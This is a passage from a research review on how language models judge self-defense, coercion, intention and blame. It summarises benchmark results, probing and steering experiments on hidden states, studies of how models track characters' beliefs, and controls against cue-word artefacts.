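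The threat to Hank's son comes closest in these studies to testing coercion, but it probably tests necessity instead. Painting over a mural is a small harm compared with a child's death, so most people said it was acceptable rather than wrong but forgivable. A test of coercion as an excuse would need a threat no worse than the act demanded, such as a stranger threatening to smash Hank's windows unless Hank smashes the neighbor's.

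A model could also get the right answer about Hank for a poor reason. Most people approved of breaking the rule in only 11 of the 54 property stories, and the incentives other than threats were sums of money from $100 to $1 million. If the threats account for most of those 11, a model could do well by answering yes whenever a story mentions killing.

The human percentages come from residents of the United States. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reuses the vignettes in several languages. It also adds scenarios that people wrote and judged directly in each language, to separate the effect of language from that of translation.

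### Context that overturns a norm

Philosophers call a moral judgment *defeasible* if a further fact, like the customer's diabetes, can overturn it. "It's wrong to break someone's nose" is a good general rule, but adding "while he is strangling you" weakens it and adding "because you dislike his clothes" strengthens it. Early moral question-answering systems learned mostly from large numbers of separate judgments. The best known, Delphi (2021), drew on 1.7 million examples. Jin and colleagues report that systems of this type scored about 70 to 85% on their own tests, and argue that such training is likely to fail in completely new situations.

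Later researchers built datasets in which an added sentence strengthens or weakens a judgment. ClarifyDelphi, a successor from 2023, instead trained a model to ask for the missing facts, rewarding it for questions whose answers could change the verdict. For "Dan broke Omar's nose", a useful question would be what Omar was doing at the time.

Modern models can still give nearly the same verdict after a change that overturns people's judgments. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) made small changes to 30 moral scenarios. People gave an average rating of 2.56 to a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. When "things for themselves" became "food for their children", which makes paying debts first a form of neglect, people's average rating fell to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.70 to 3.81. This result comes from one item and one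 small model.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) is the largest recent test. Sauter and Schirmer took 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, used GPT-4o to write up to three variations of each, and reviewed the variations by hand. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and killing its leader is the only way to save them. One variation spells out the benefits of the killing, which could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Another describes the hostages' terrified screams. In the third, the hostages are "your family".

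The researchers tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered every version 60 times, with three question formats, both orders of the options and ten repetitions. The shift for a scenario is

P(break the rule | added context) − P(break the rule | original story).

Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule. Most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points, and models that followed the rules strictly at first shifted about as much as the others. For the rule against killing, the average shift was 10.1 points when the story spelled out the benefits, 4.7 when it described suffering and 4.1 when the victims were close to the agent.

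A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found the opposite order.

| Added context | Shift among people |
|---|---|
| Benefits of breaking the rule | 8.3 points |
| Vivid suffering | 10.5 points |
| A close relationship | 12.2 points |

Sauter and Schirmer suggest that people react more to emotional cues and models more to explicit arguments. They told survey participants to answer by intuition, which may have exaggerated the difference. They also conclude that a model can agree with people about the original dilemmas without changing its answers where people change theirs. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people most often, in 65% of cases, yet the correlations between its changes and people's were only 0.28 to 0.50. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance, so most of the differences between models are too uncertain to interpret.

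These shifts are small compared with the effect of a real exception. Approval of cutting in line was 84 points higher when the person had diabetes than when they had a flight in three hours. Anyone can guess that kidnapping is terrifying, so the hostages' screams add almost nothing to the case for killing the gang leader, and a good judge might not change the verdict in response. The study therefore measures both how easily a model gives way to pressure and how well it responds to reasons.

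All the variations also push toward breaking the rule. A model that grew more permissive whenever a story became longer would show positive shifts for the benefits and the suffering, which added ten words or more, but little shift for the relationship, which hardly changed the length. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they included no morally irrelevant changes for comparison. Such changes would help, as would contexts that count against breaking the rule, such as the police being about to free the hostages.

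Sauter and Schirmer also used steering to control these shifts in one small Llama model. They computed a direction by averaging the difference between hidden states with and without the added context, giving more weight to dilemmas where the context had made the model more willing to break the rule. Adding this direction increased the shifts and subtracting it removed them, but steering lowered scores on other tests by one to three percentage points. Because of the weighting, the direction may partly represent breaking the rule regardless of the reason.

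### Self-defense in criminal cases

The most relevant evidence on self-defense comes from research on predicting court judgments. Many civil-law countries decide guilt in three stages, and Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, had models do the same. The model first decides whether the act fits the definition of the offense, then whether something such as self-defense made it lawful, and finally whether something such as insanity means the defendant isn't responsible. At each stage, a second copy of the model argues for acquittal as a defense lawyer before the first copy decides.

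The table shows how a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, judged Chinese cases. Researchers created the innocent cases by rewriting guilty ones to remove the basis for a conviction.

| Method | Guilty defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| Three stages | 21.8% | 17.9% |
| Three stages and a summary of the key facts | 96.1% | 53.2% |
| The same, with the defense lawyer | 66.1% | 10.7% |

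When asked directly, the model convicted guilty and innocent defendants at exactly the same rate, so its verdicts contained no information about guilt. Combining stages and key facts helped a great deal, but the model still convicted more than half of the innocent defendants. Jeong and Lee call this tendency *guilty bias* and attribute it to training texts that describe the facts as the prosecution sees them.

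The defense lawyer prevented most of these wrongful convictions, but many guilty defendants also went free. On another set of rewritten cases, the lawyer lowered the conviction rate from 98.0% to 78.4% for guilty defendants and from 38.8% to 23.2% for innocent ones, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight that moves the threshold for conviction, not as an aid to reasoning. They defend the trade-off by arguing that a false acquittal is easier to correct than a false conviction.

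Jeong and Lee also collected 3,412 real Korean judgments. Qwen convicted 84.5% of the innocent defendants without the lawyer and 16.7% with it, while GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell only from 59.7% to 58.5%. These figures combine every ground for acquittal, so we can't tell from them how often a model convicts someone who acted in self-defense. Also, if the prosecutor's account in a case description leaves out the victim's attack, a model that convicts may be judging the text correctly.

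Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, came closer to a controlled test with 11,478 matched pairs of cases covering 261 Chinese criminal charges. The cases in a pair share a charge and most of their facts but differ in one decisive condition, which belongs to one of the same three stages. A model that convicts in both cases has missed that condition, whereas acquitting in both shows only leniency. Separate error rates for each stage would measure how models treat justifications and excuses, provided that someone also checked which conditions the pairs at each stage contain.

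Wang and colleagues wanted to correct wrongful convictions without freeing the guilty. Using pairs of innocent and guilty cases that a model had judged correctly, they computed the difference between its hidden states for the two cases. Adding this difference to the hidden states for cases the model had wrongly convicted could reverse 71 to 83% of those verdicts, depending on the legal stage. But the same change made the model less confident about convicting in the matching guilty cases. A difference computed from all three stages together worked almost as well, reversing 71 to 77%. This suggests that much of the effect was a general push toward "not guilty", and only a small part was specific to self-defense or insanity.

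Two other legal studies are related but don't test how models judge these defenses. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) has models act as jurors in cases that may involve self-defense, necessity or duress (the legal term for coercion). It studies how the defendant's speech affects the verdict. The speech must not introduce decisive new facts, so any change in the verdict reflects persuasion. *Judge AI* uses a fictional case about trapped cave explorers who kill one of their group to survive. The model read the full text, including the fictional judges' reasoning, and had to predict their votes rather than give its own verdict on necessity.

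### Separate questions for the act and the agent

A single rating of wrongness cannot show whether a model thinks Dan did the right thing or only that he deserves sympathy. Suppose a model rates the deliberate punch 9 out of 10 and the punch under threat 5. It might think the threat partly justified the punch. Or it might think the punch was just as wrong as the deliberate one, but give a lower rating because Dan deserves less blame.

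Three questions together can tell these apart. The table shows the answers that the usual theory of justifications and excuses predicts.

| Version | Was the punch permissible? | How responsible is Dan for it? | How much blame does he deserve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | No | Fully | A lot |
| Self-defense | Yes | Fully | None |
| Under threat | No | Less | Some |

The question about responsibility follows Yu and colleagues' distinction between responsibility and blame. On their account, coercion reduces responsibility, while justifications and excuses affect how much people blame someone they hold responsible. Dan is fully responsible for punching Omar in self-defense, because he chose to do it, but nobody should blame him. However, the kidney vignettes suggest that models may confuse responsibility with blame, so the question about permissibility is the safest way to identify a justification.

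Lawyers often hold that a bystander may help someone whose act is justified, but not someone who merely has an excuse. If Omar is strangling Dan, a friend may help Dan fight him off. If Dan is hitting an innocent Omar because of a third person's threat, the friend should protect Omar, even if Dan deserves sympathy. A model that confuses justification with excuse could rate Dan's blame reasonably and still give the friend dangerous advice.

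Jeong and Lee build this separation into their three-stage procedure. The model stops as soon as it finds a ground for acquittal, so each acquittal comes with a reason. Models are much worse at finding the right reason than at acquitting. On the real Korean cases, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.08 out of 1 for its reasoning about the stages, and 0.34 with the defense lawyer's help. Researchers who check only the verdict would count an acquittal on the wrong ground as correct.

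### A direct test of self-defense and coercion

Searches turned up no studies from 2025 or 2026 that change only an attack or a threat and then ask models for their own moral verdict on the act and the agent. Such an experiment would need only short vignettes and a group of people to answer the same questions.

Vignettes about self-defense should vary the conditions that make the defense valid. Dan could punch Omar while Omar is strangling him, or a week later, in which case the punch is revenge. Dan could also mistake Omar's attempt to hug him for an attack. His belief might then excuse the punch or even justify it, and theorists disagree about which. Finally, Dan's response could be disproportionate, as when Omar shoves him lightly and Dan stabs him.

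Judgments of coerced acts should depend mainly on how the threatened harm compares with the harm demanded. The threat could be a smashed window, a beating or death, and the agent could be told to inflict any of these harms on someone else. When the threat is far worse than the demand, as with Hank's mural, people should mostly call the act permissible. When the two are about equal, people should still call the act wrong but blame the agent less. When the demand is far worse, as when someone kills to avoid a beating, people should blame the agent almost as much as if there had been no threat.

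Two differences would summarize the results for each combination:

- effect on the act = share of "permissible" answers with the threat − share without it
- effect on the agent = average blame without the threat − average blame with it

A justification should have a large effect on a model's judgments of both the act and the agent. An excuse should have a large effect on its judgment of the agent but almost none on its judgment of the act. Researchers should ask each question in a separate conversation so that one answer does not influence the next. If the blame a model assigns fell by the same amount for every threat, whatever the agent had to do to avoid it, the model's judgments would depend on whether there was a threat but not on how the threat compared with the harm.

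## Intention, foreknowledge and coercion in hidden states

A model's verdict on a coerced act reveals little about how the model represents the coercion. Yu and colleagues' study of responsibility and blame, the source of the artillery story, is the most direct search for facts like coercion inside language models. They looked for five facts about each agent in the models' hidden states, then altered those states to see whether the verdicts changed.

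### Five facts about each agent

Yu and colleagues took the five factors from psychological theories of blame, including the path model.

| Factor | Present if the agent |
|---|---|
| Intention | Performed the action deliberately |
| Voluntariness | Acted freely, without coercion, orders or pressure from the situation |
| Foreknowledge | Knew that the harm could follow, or should have foreseen it |
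| Controllability | Had the practical means to prevent the harm |
| Obligation | Had a duty to prevent the harm |

By these definitions, the general in the artillery story ordered the strike deliberately but without foreknowledge. The platoon leader acted deliberately and knowingly, and was free to choose the empty building. The soldier also acted deliberately and knowingly, but under orders.

The benchmark has 7,639 questions in English and Chinese. Each asks how responsible or blameworthy one agent is, with "no", "low", "medium" and "high" as the possible answers. About five-eighths of the questions come from vignettes based on 11 templates, which cover eight types of event, such as traffic accidents, food allergies and military strikes. The rest come from Reddit posts about personal conflicts, which a language model rewrote as short stories with fictional names.

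Two psychology experts independently answered 8,800 questions. Yu and colleagues kept the 86.8% on which the experts agreed and used their shared answers as the correct ones. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with two specialists on fairly clear cases, which the public may judge differently.

Foreknowledge varies in all 11 vignette templates and intention in eight, but voluntariness and obligation always depend on the agent's role. A soldier who acts under orders in one version never acts freely in another, so the vignettes contain no minimal pairs about coercion. The pressure on these agents also comes from a superior's orders rather than a threat like the one Dan faced.

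### How well models matched the experts

Yu and colleagues tested 32 models. The best, xAI's Grok-4.3, matched the experts on 58% of the questions, with 56% for responsibility and 60% for blame. Always answering "high" would have matched about 43% of the responsibility labels and 32% of the blame labels, so Grok's advantage over this baseline was much larger for blame.

Grok was better at ranking the agents within a story than at assigning exact levels. Its rankings had an average correlation with the experts' of 0.70 for blame and 0.55 for responsibility. The correlation for responsibility was only 0.32 in stories about chains of command, compared with 0.67 in stories where no agent had to supervise or obey another. So even the best model often disagreed with the experts about how to divide responsibility between those who give orders and those who follow them.

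Some models also did worse when the agent lacked foreknowledge. GPT-5-mini matched 60% of the blame labels for agents who foresaw the harm or should have, but 36% for agents who neither foresaw it nor should have. Grok's scores for the two groups were almost equal, at 61% and 59%. The groups differ in other ways, and accuracy doesn't show whether GPT-5-mini blamed people too much or too little.

Reminding the models of the five factors helped only slightly. Averaged over all models, accuracy was 40.5% with a direct question, 41.9% when the prompt asked for an analysis of each factor, and 43.1% when it just asked for step-by-step reasoning. A simple rule that was given the correct value of every factor still matched only 47% of the blame labels and 34% of the responsibility labels. The factors may be hard to weigh, or the experts may have considered facts that the five factors leave out.

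### How the probes read the factors

Yu and colleagues probed five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each model reasoned step by step before answering, and the researchers took the hidden state from which the model predicted the answer word. They trained a separate linear probe for each factor at each layer.

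For the vignettes, each probe was trained on seven types of event and tested on the eighth. A probe tested on the artillery story was trained on traffic accidents, drownings and other events, but no military strikes. It could not succeed by memorizing details such as the abandoned buildings, though it could still rely on expressions that appear in many stories, such as "did not know".

The test on the Reddit stories was easier because the researchers split them into training and test sets at random. The main scores combine both kinds of story, so they do not separately show how well the probes did on unfamiliar types of event.

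Decodability here is the average of a probe's accuracy on cases where the factor is present and its accuracy on cases where it is absent, so a probe can't score well by always giving the more common answer. For example, intention was present in 71% of the questions, but a probe that always predicted "present" would score only 50%.

A probe trained on the hidden state just before the answer might be detecting statements in the model's own written analysis, such as "the general did not know". Yu and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Average decodability was slightly higher there, at 73.8% compared with 71.1%, so the models had already extracted much of this information while processing the prompt.

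### How the steering test works

To test whether a factor affects verdicts, Yu and colleagues used the probe's weights w as a steering direction. The probes for different factors may overlap, since deliberate acts also tend to be voluntary, so the researchers first removed the part of w that the other probes could account for:

v̂ = w − W(WᵀW + γI)⁻¹Wᵀw.

The columns of W are the weights of the other probes, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Dividing v̂ by its length gives the final direction v.

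For a small example, suppose hidden states had only two numbers, the intention probe had weights (3, 4), and the only other probe, for obligation, had weights (1, 0). If γ is close to zero, the formula removes the overlap (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4), which becomes v = (0, 1). The researchers then replace the hidden state h with

h + ηαv,

where η is 1 to strengthen the factor or −1 to weaken it, and α is the size of the change. The main experiments used α = 8. If h is (2, 1), strengthening intention gives (2, 9) and weakening it gives (2, −7). The first number, which the obligation probe reads, stays the same.

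For each question, every possible change has to move the answer in the predicted direction, which is up when η is 1 and down when η is −1. An answer of "high" can't go up and an answer of "no" can't go down, so each has only one possible change. The following answers are made up.

| Original answer | Factor strengthened | Factor weakened | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | High | Low | Yes |
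| Medium | High | Medium | No |
| No | Low | Not tested | Yes |
| High | Not tested | High | No |

A factor passes if significantly more than half of the questions are successes. With 100 questions, it would need at least 63 successes. It must also pass two comparisons, in which the steered answer has to differ in the predicted direction from the answer after an equally large push. The push follows a random direction in one comparison and a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels in the other.

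This test is demanding, since a direction that correctly moved 55 of 100 answers would fail even though it clearly influenced the model. Failing is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a factor. But the significance calculation treats all questions as independent, even though several can come from the same story, so a narrow pass is less certain than it looks.

### Results for the five factors

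| Factor | Decodability | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Close to 90% in the three larger models | Passed in all five models, for responsibility and blame |
| Obligation | Close to 90% in the three larger models | Passed in all five models, for responsibility and blame |
| Foreknowledge | Lower, especially in the two smallest models | Passed for both questions in the Llama models, but only for responsibility in the Qwen models |
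| Voluntariness | Varied between models | Passed at some middle layers in every model |
| Controllability | Varied between models | Passed at only a few isolated layers |

Steering worked best about 60% of the way through the layers, where 33 of the 50 combinations (five models, five factors and two questions) passed, compared with six at 20% and nine at the final layer. At the 60% depth, all 20 combinations involving intention or obligation passed, as did 13 of the 30 involving the other three factors.

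The high scores for obligation may partly reflect the benchmark's design. An agent's role determines obligation in the vignettes, so a probe could score well by recognizing parents and supervisors. This wouldn't work for foreknowledge, because the same role appears both with and without it. That may be one reason foreknowledge scores are lower, but it can't be the only one, since intention also varies within most roles and the probes still score well on it.

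In the two Qwen models, the foreknowledge direction passed only for responsibility. This is surprising because lack of foreknowledge is a standard excuse, so the direction should affect blame at least as much as responsibility. The Qwen models also matched the experts' blame labels better than the other three models did. They may take foreknowledge into account in a way that a single direction does not capture.

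Steering at the end of the prompt was also less reliable than steering just before the answer, even though the factors were, on average, at least as easy to decode at the earlier position. Steering there had some of the predicted effects, mostly in the Llama models. The model may weaken or overwrite an early change as it writes out its reasoning.

### Deliberate action and intended harm

Yu and colleagues define intention as performing the action deliberately, whether or not the agent meant any harm. They note that other theories, including the path model, apply the word to the outcome instead.

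| Story | Intention | Foreknowledge | Voluntariness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace serves what she knows is poison | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grace serves poison that she has good reason to think is sugar | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dan punches Omar to hurt him | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dan swats at a wasp in a crowded kitchen and hits Omar | Yes | Yes, because he should have looked | Yes |
| Dan punches Omar in a boxing match | Yes | Yes | Yes |
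| Dan punches Omar because of a threat | Yes | Yes | No |

A perfect intention probe would give the same reading whether or not Grace knew the powder was poison, because she puts it in the coffee on purpose in both cases. The cases differ only in foreknowledge, which the probes detect less accurately than intention. Evidence that models represent intention therefore does not show that they distinguish accidents from malice.

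Combining the factors solves only part of the problem. Foreknowledge covers both agents who knew about a danger and those who should have known, so malice and carelessness can have identical labels, even though the Model Penal Code distinguishes acting purposely from acting negligently. No factor records what the agent wanted, although Cushman found that desire affects people's judgments separately from belief. The assault and the boxing match also have the same labels, because no factor represents consent.

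The benchmark includes only harmful outcomes, so the data for these probes also contains no failed attempts. Like the brain patterns in Koster-Hale and colleagues' experiments, the probes might not distinguish failed attempts from neutral acts.

### What the controls rule out

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored close to chance, so the real probes did not succeed merely by finding accidental patterns among the thousands of numbers in a hidden state. This control does not show which feature of the stories the real probes used.

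To test whether wording alone was enough to make these predictions, Yu and colleagues trained classifiers on short sequences of letters from each story. The hidden-state probes beat these classifiers at most layers in the three larger models, but not consistently in the two smallest. But the text-only classifiers apparently received the story without the question. If so, they had to make the same prediction for the general, the platoon leader and the soldier, because all three appear in one text. A hidden-state probe could beat them just by using information about which agent the question was about. A fairer comparison would give the text-only classifier the agent's name and the sentences that mention it.

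The random-direction control is more informative, because steering can fail it even when a probe does well. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe could predict how settled a model was on its next action. But pushing hidden states along a direction associated with an action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of the same size. The intention and obligation directions passed this control in all five models, so their effects depend on the direction of the push and not only on its size.

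The probe directions could still be directions for harsh verdicts. When a model is about to answer, its hidden state must contain information about the verdict, and verdicts tend to be harsher for deliberate acts. An intention probe could therefore succeed partly by detecting that the answer will be "high". Steering along its direction would then raise blame without changing what the model represents about the agent's mind. Neither the shuffled-label control nor the random-direction control rules this out. Shuffling the labels removes their correlation with the verdict as well as with intention, and a random direction is unlikely to match either.

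Removing the overlap between probes should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it. Suppose each probe's weights are the sum of a part unique to that probe and a shared part that signals a harsh verdict, and that all these parts are equally long and perpendicular to one another. With γ close to zero, the formula leaves one-fifth of the shared part in each direction. After rescaling, a push of size 8 would still move the hidden state about 1.5 units toward harsher verdicts.

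The differences between factors are some evidence against this explanation. If all five directions mainly represented harshness, controllability should have passed about as often as intention, unless its probe was worse at detecting the upcoming verdict.

A better experiment would vary the factor and the verdict independently. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, did this with moral questions framed around either rules or consequences, pairing each framing with both permissive and prohibitive verdicts. In three models, Shi found one direction for the framing and another for the verdict. Each direction was almost uncorrelated with the other factor (correlations below 0.04). A similar experiment on intention would need deliberate acts that deserve no blame, such as boxing or self-defense, and unintentional harms that deserve a lot of blame, such as those caused by gross carelessness.

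Researchers could also ask the model factual questions after steering. Strengthening foreknowledge in the artillery story should make the model more likely to answer that the general knew about the workers. If steering changed only how much blame the model assigned, the direction would probably represent something closer to the verdict.

### Steering models that judge badly

Another problem with the steering test is that intention and obligation passed it in the two smallest models, which did little or no better than chance at matching the experts' answers. Llama-3.2-1B matched the experts on about 14% of the responsibility questions and 16% of the blame questions, while random guessing among the four answers would match 25%. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B matched them on 29% and 25%, and its rankings of the agents had almost no correlation with the experts'.

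Steering can move a model's answers in the direction the theory predicts even if those answers normally have little to do with the facts. Such a model may contain useful information about intention that it fails to use, or its answers may simply be easy to push up and down. Either way, a successful steering test does not show that a factor such as intention guides the model's ordinary judgments.

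High decodability didn't guarantee good judgment either. The intention and obligation probes scored close to 90% in both Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen models, but Llama's own judgments matched only 33% of the blame labels, compared with 45% for Qwen3-4B. The brain study did find a link between decodability and judgment, but a similar link would be hard to detect with only five models.

Yu and colleagues probed models far smaller than current chatbots. Among the 23 open-weight models they ran themselves, agreement with the experts tended to rise with size, so larger models may use these factors more consistently. Probing larger models requires access to their hidden states, which companies do not usually provide for their best models.

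### How models represent what characters believe

Whether Grace is guilty depends on what she believed about the powder. Several studies have looked for characters' beliefs in hidden states, using stories without any moral question.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories in which someone may miss an important change. In one, a barista fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk, which the barista may or may not see. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and trained probes to predict whether it was true and, separately, whether the barista believed it.

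In the language model Mistral-7B, many attention heads carried information about the truth. Most carried no information about the barista's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that processes video, in which many attention heads carried information about a character's beliefs.

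Zhu and colleagues then steered the model along a direction that represented the character as believing a false statement. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly.

| Model | Character is mistaken | Character is right | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 66% | 85% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 74% | 63% | 38% |

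Random directions had almost no effect. The last column matters most, because a model that only became more inclined to call characters mistaken would improve in the first column and get worse in the second. Mistral's large gain in the last column shows that it became better at telling the versions apart. DeepSeek's score there barely changed, so steering mostly made it more inclined to call characters mistaken. Steering along the same direction also raised Mistral's accuracy in predicting what mistaken characters would do from 30% to 40%. This suggests the model can use the representation for more than questions about belief.

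Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, examined how models keep a belief apart from the truth, using simple texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that models store the color in one set of directions, the *slot*, and use another set, the *router*, to select which color to report.

To test the slot, the researchers copied the relevant part of the hidden state from a text with a different color. This changed the answer about reality almost as easily as the answer about Anna's belief, so the slot does not determine whether a color is believed or real. The router acts at the end of the question. Copying its contents from a text about another object made the model switch between the color Anna believed and the real one, but it never reported the other object's color. When they removed the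 belief router from one model, its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero.

Their experiment also shows how a successful probe can mislead. A linear probe at the color word distinguished believed colors from real ones with 100% accuracy, but the slot at that word, which controlled the color in the answer, worked the same way for both. A researcher who relied on the probe would have looked for the distinction in the wrong place, and the same could happen with the probes for intention and foreknowledge.

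When a story says only what a character saw, a model has to infer what the character believes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a mechanism that returns to the action the character observed when a question asks about the belief. Steele and colleagues build on this work. In their tests, changing which of two painters an observer saw changed the model's answer about the observer's belief in about 99% of cases. The three 3-billion-parameter models they tested could not do this task reliably, but the three 7-billion-parameter models could. Two of the five models that Yu and colleagues probed are smaller than that, which may help explain why foreknowledge was hardest to read in them.

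Such a mechanism may not be specific to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found attention heads that detect when a representation, such as a person's belief or an out-of-date photograph, differs from the current state of the world. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether models have additional mechanisms for beliefs.

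To judge Grace, the model would need to represent what she believed as well as detect a mismatch. A general mismatch detector would respond the same way to the accident and the failed attempt, because she is mistaken in both.

According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), representations of other people's beliefs become more reliable with model size and instruction tuning, but they change with irrelevant details of the prompt. Representations of what is true are more stable. A model could therefore represent the fact that the powder was poison more reliably than Grace's belief that it was sugar.

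### Connecting beliefs to blame

These studies examine what characters believe or will do, and none appears to have examined who deserves blame. Research on moral representations has mostly had other aims. For instance, the probes in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* distinguish moral topics such as fairness and loyalty, while Raimondi and colleagues looked for the layers responsible for the side-effect effect. Yu and colleagues come closest to linking mental states to blame, but their foreknowledge factor does not separate what agents knew from what they should have known.

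A model that can report a belief might still ignore it when assigning blame. In Steele and colleagues' experiments, when a question did not specify a perspective, the answer was the real color in 75 to 100% of cases. "How much blame does Grace deserve?" doesn't mention her belief either, so a model has to take that belief into account without being asked.

Researchers have tested this connection in people. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation* (2010), participants relied less on the agent's mental state when magnetic pulses disrupted the region, either before or during the judgment.

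The equivalent experiment on a model would remove the representation of Grace's belief and then ask about blame. If the model used the actual facts instead, as it did with the cup, it would judge her as if she knew what the powder was. The table applies this prediction to the made-up ratings used earlier for the four versions of her story.

| Version | Blame with her belief intact | Predicted blame without it |
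|---|---|---|
| Neutral act | 1 | 1 |
| Accidental harm | 3 | 8 |
| Attempted harm | 7 | 1 |
| Intended harm | 8 | 8 |

Blame should rise for the accident, fall for the failed attempt and stay the same in the other two versions. A direction that only made verdicts harsher could not produce this pattern, because it would not lower blame for the failed attempt. Steele and colleagues located the router using questions about belief and reality, so researchers would first have to find where the model represents the belief when asked about blame.

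## Controls for cue words, wording and question format

A model can give the right verdict on an accident without detecting that it was accidental. It may be responding to the word "accidentally", to a story it saw in training, or to the lenient answer being listed first. Similarly, the probes that Yu and colleagues trained to detect foreknowledge could have relied on phrases such as "did not know". Controls for these problems vary the suspected cue while keeping the underlying fact constant, or vary the fact while keeping the cue constant.

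| What the model or probe may react to | Control |
|---|---|
| A word in the question, such as "morally" | Ask the question without the word |
| Anything good or bad, moral or not | Add pairs that differ by another standard, such as manners |
| Quirks of the texts used to find a component | Test the component on new texts |
| Familiar wording | Change a few words so that the meaning reverses |
| A relevant fact that stands out | Put the fact among irrelevant details |
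| The label or position of an answer | Relabel and reorder the answers |
| A word in the story, such as "accidentally" | Use the word where no accident causes the harm, and describe accidents without it |

### Heads that serve every kind of judgment

Liga and colleagues start from the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model may complete with "justified" or "wrong". Researchers can find attention heads that change this answer. But such a head could respond to moral content, to judgments of conduct in general, or just to the word "morally".

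To separate these possibilities, the researchers wrote minimal pairs of short phrases, each with a better and a worse version. Five people rated the pairs without knowing their intended categories, and the researchers kept the 227 pairs whose ratings matched those categories.

| Kind of pair | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting or mocking a crying child at the playground |
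| Other norms | 107 | Greeting or avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain or severe drought |

The other norms cover prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and the quality of evidence. The researchers showed every phrase to 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, followed by either "is morally" or just "is". They measured how much more probability each model gave to positive words such as "acceptable" than to negative ones such as "wrong".

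They then used activation patching, copying the output of one attention head at a time from the better version of a pair into the worse one. The resulting change in the score is the head's effect. To compare heads across pairs, they divided each effect by the total for the pair:

share of head h = |effect of h| / (sum of |effects| of all heads).

Suppose a model has three heads, with effects of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 on a moral pair and 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05 on an etiquette pair. All three effects are twice as large on the moral pair, so the first head contributes 60% of the total on both pairs and is no more specialized in morality than the other two.

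An earlier search had identified ten heads in each model that seemed specifically moral. On the new pairs, their average share was the same for moral pairs as for other norms when the prompt contained "morally" (a ratio of 1.00, with a 97.5% confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads without it, so they weren't responding only to "morally". Liga and colleagues conclude that the heads belong to a general circuit for evaluation.

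With "morally" in the prompt, replacing these heads' output with its average reduced the models' preference for the better version by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on other norms. The researchers repeated the test on 400 short moral scenarios from ETHICS, a public benchmark. Half described acceptable acts, such as training a dog to shake hands, and half described unacceptable ones, such as smothering a crying baby. Removing the heads reduced the difference in scores between the two groups by 37 to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%.

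Attention heads that make a model judge Dan less harshly when he was swatting at a wasp could likewise belong to this general circuit rather than representing his intent.

### Misleading comparisons

The earlier search shows how easily the wrong controls can make a component look specialized for morality. Its control phrases were about neutral matters such as the weather in Paris, ended in phrases like "is typically", and used different answer words from the moral pairs. In one small Llama model, the average head had 2.25 times as large an effect on the moral pairs as on these controls. When the researchers instead used other norms followed by "is morally", with the same answer words as the moral pairs, the ratio was 1.03, so nearly all of the apparent specialization had come from the choice of controls.

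When heads are selected and tested on the same pairs, some will look more specialized than they are because their large effects on those pairs are partly due to chance. Liga and colleagues therefore also chose ten heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. They then did the reverse, choosing heads for other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, each group of heads had almost no advantage on its own kind of pair (ratios of 1.04 and 1.01).

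A study of intent could use the same check. If heads chosen for their effect in stories about intent look specialized, the researchers should also choose heads for an unrelated fact, such as whether the harm happened indoors. If those heads looked equally specialized, the first result would be little evidence of heads specialized for intent.

### Features that mostly detect a word

Liga and colleagues also studied the *features* learned by a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, and its weight is the feature's activation. Researchers often name a feature after the texts that activate it most.

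In one Llama model, an initial search found 91 features whose activations changed more within moral pairs than within neutral pairs. Swapping the prompt endings showed what these features were detecting.

| Content of the phrase | Ending | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "is morally" | 0.150 |
| Other norms | "is morally" | 0.108 |
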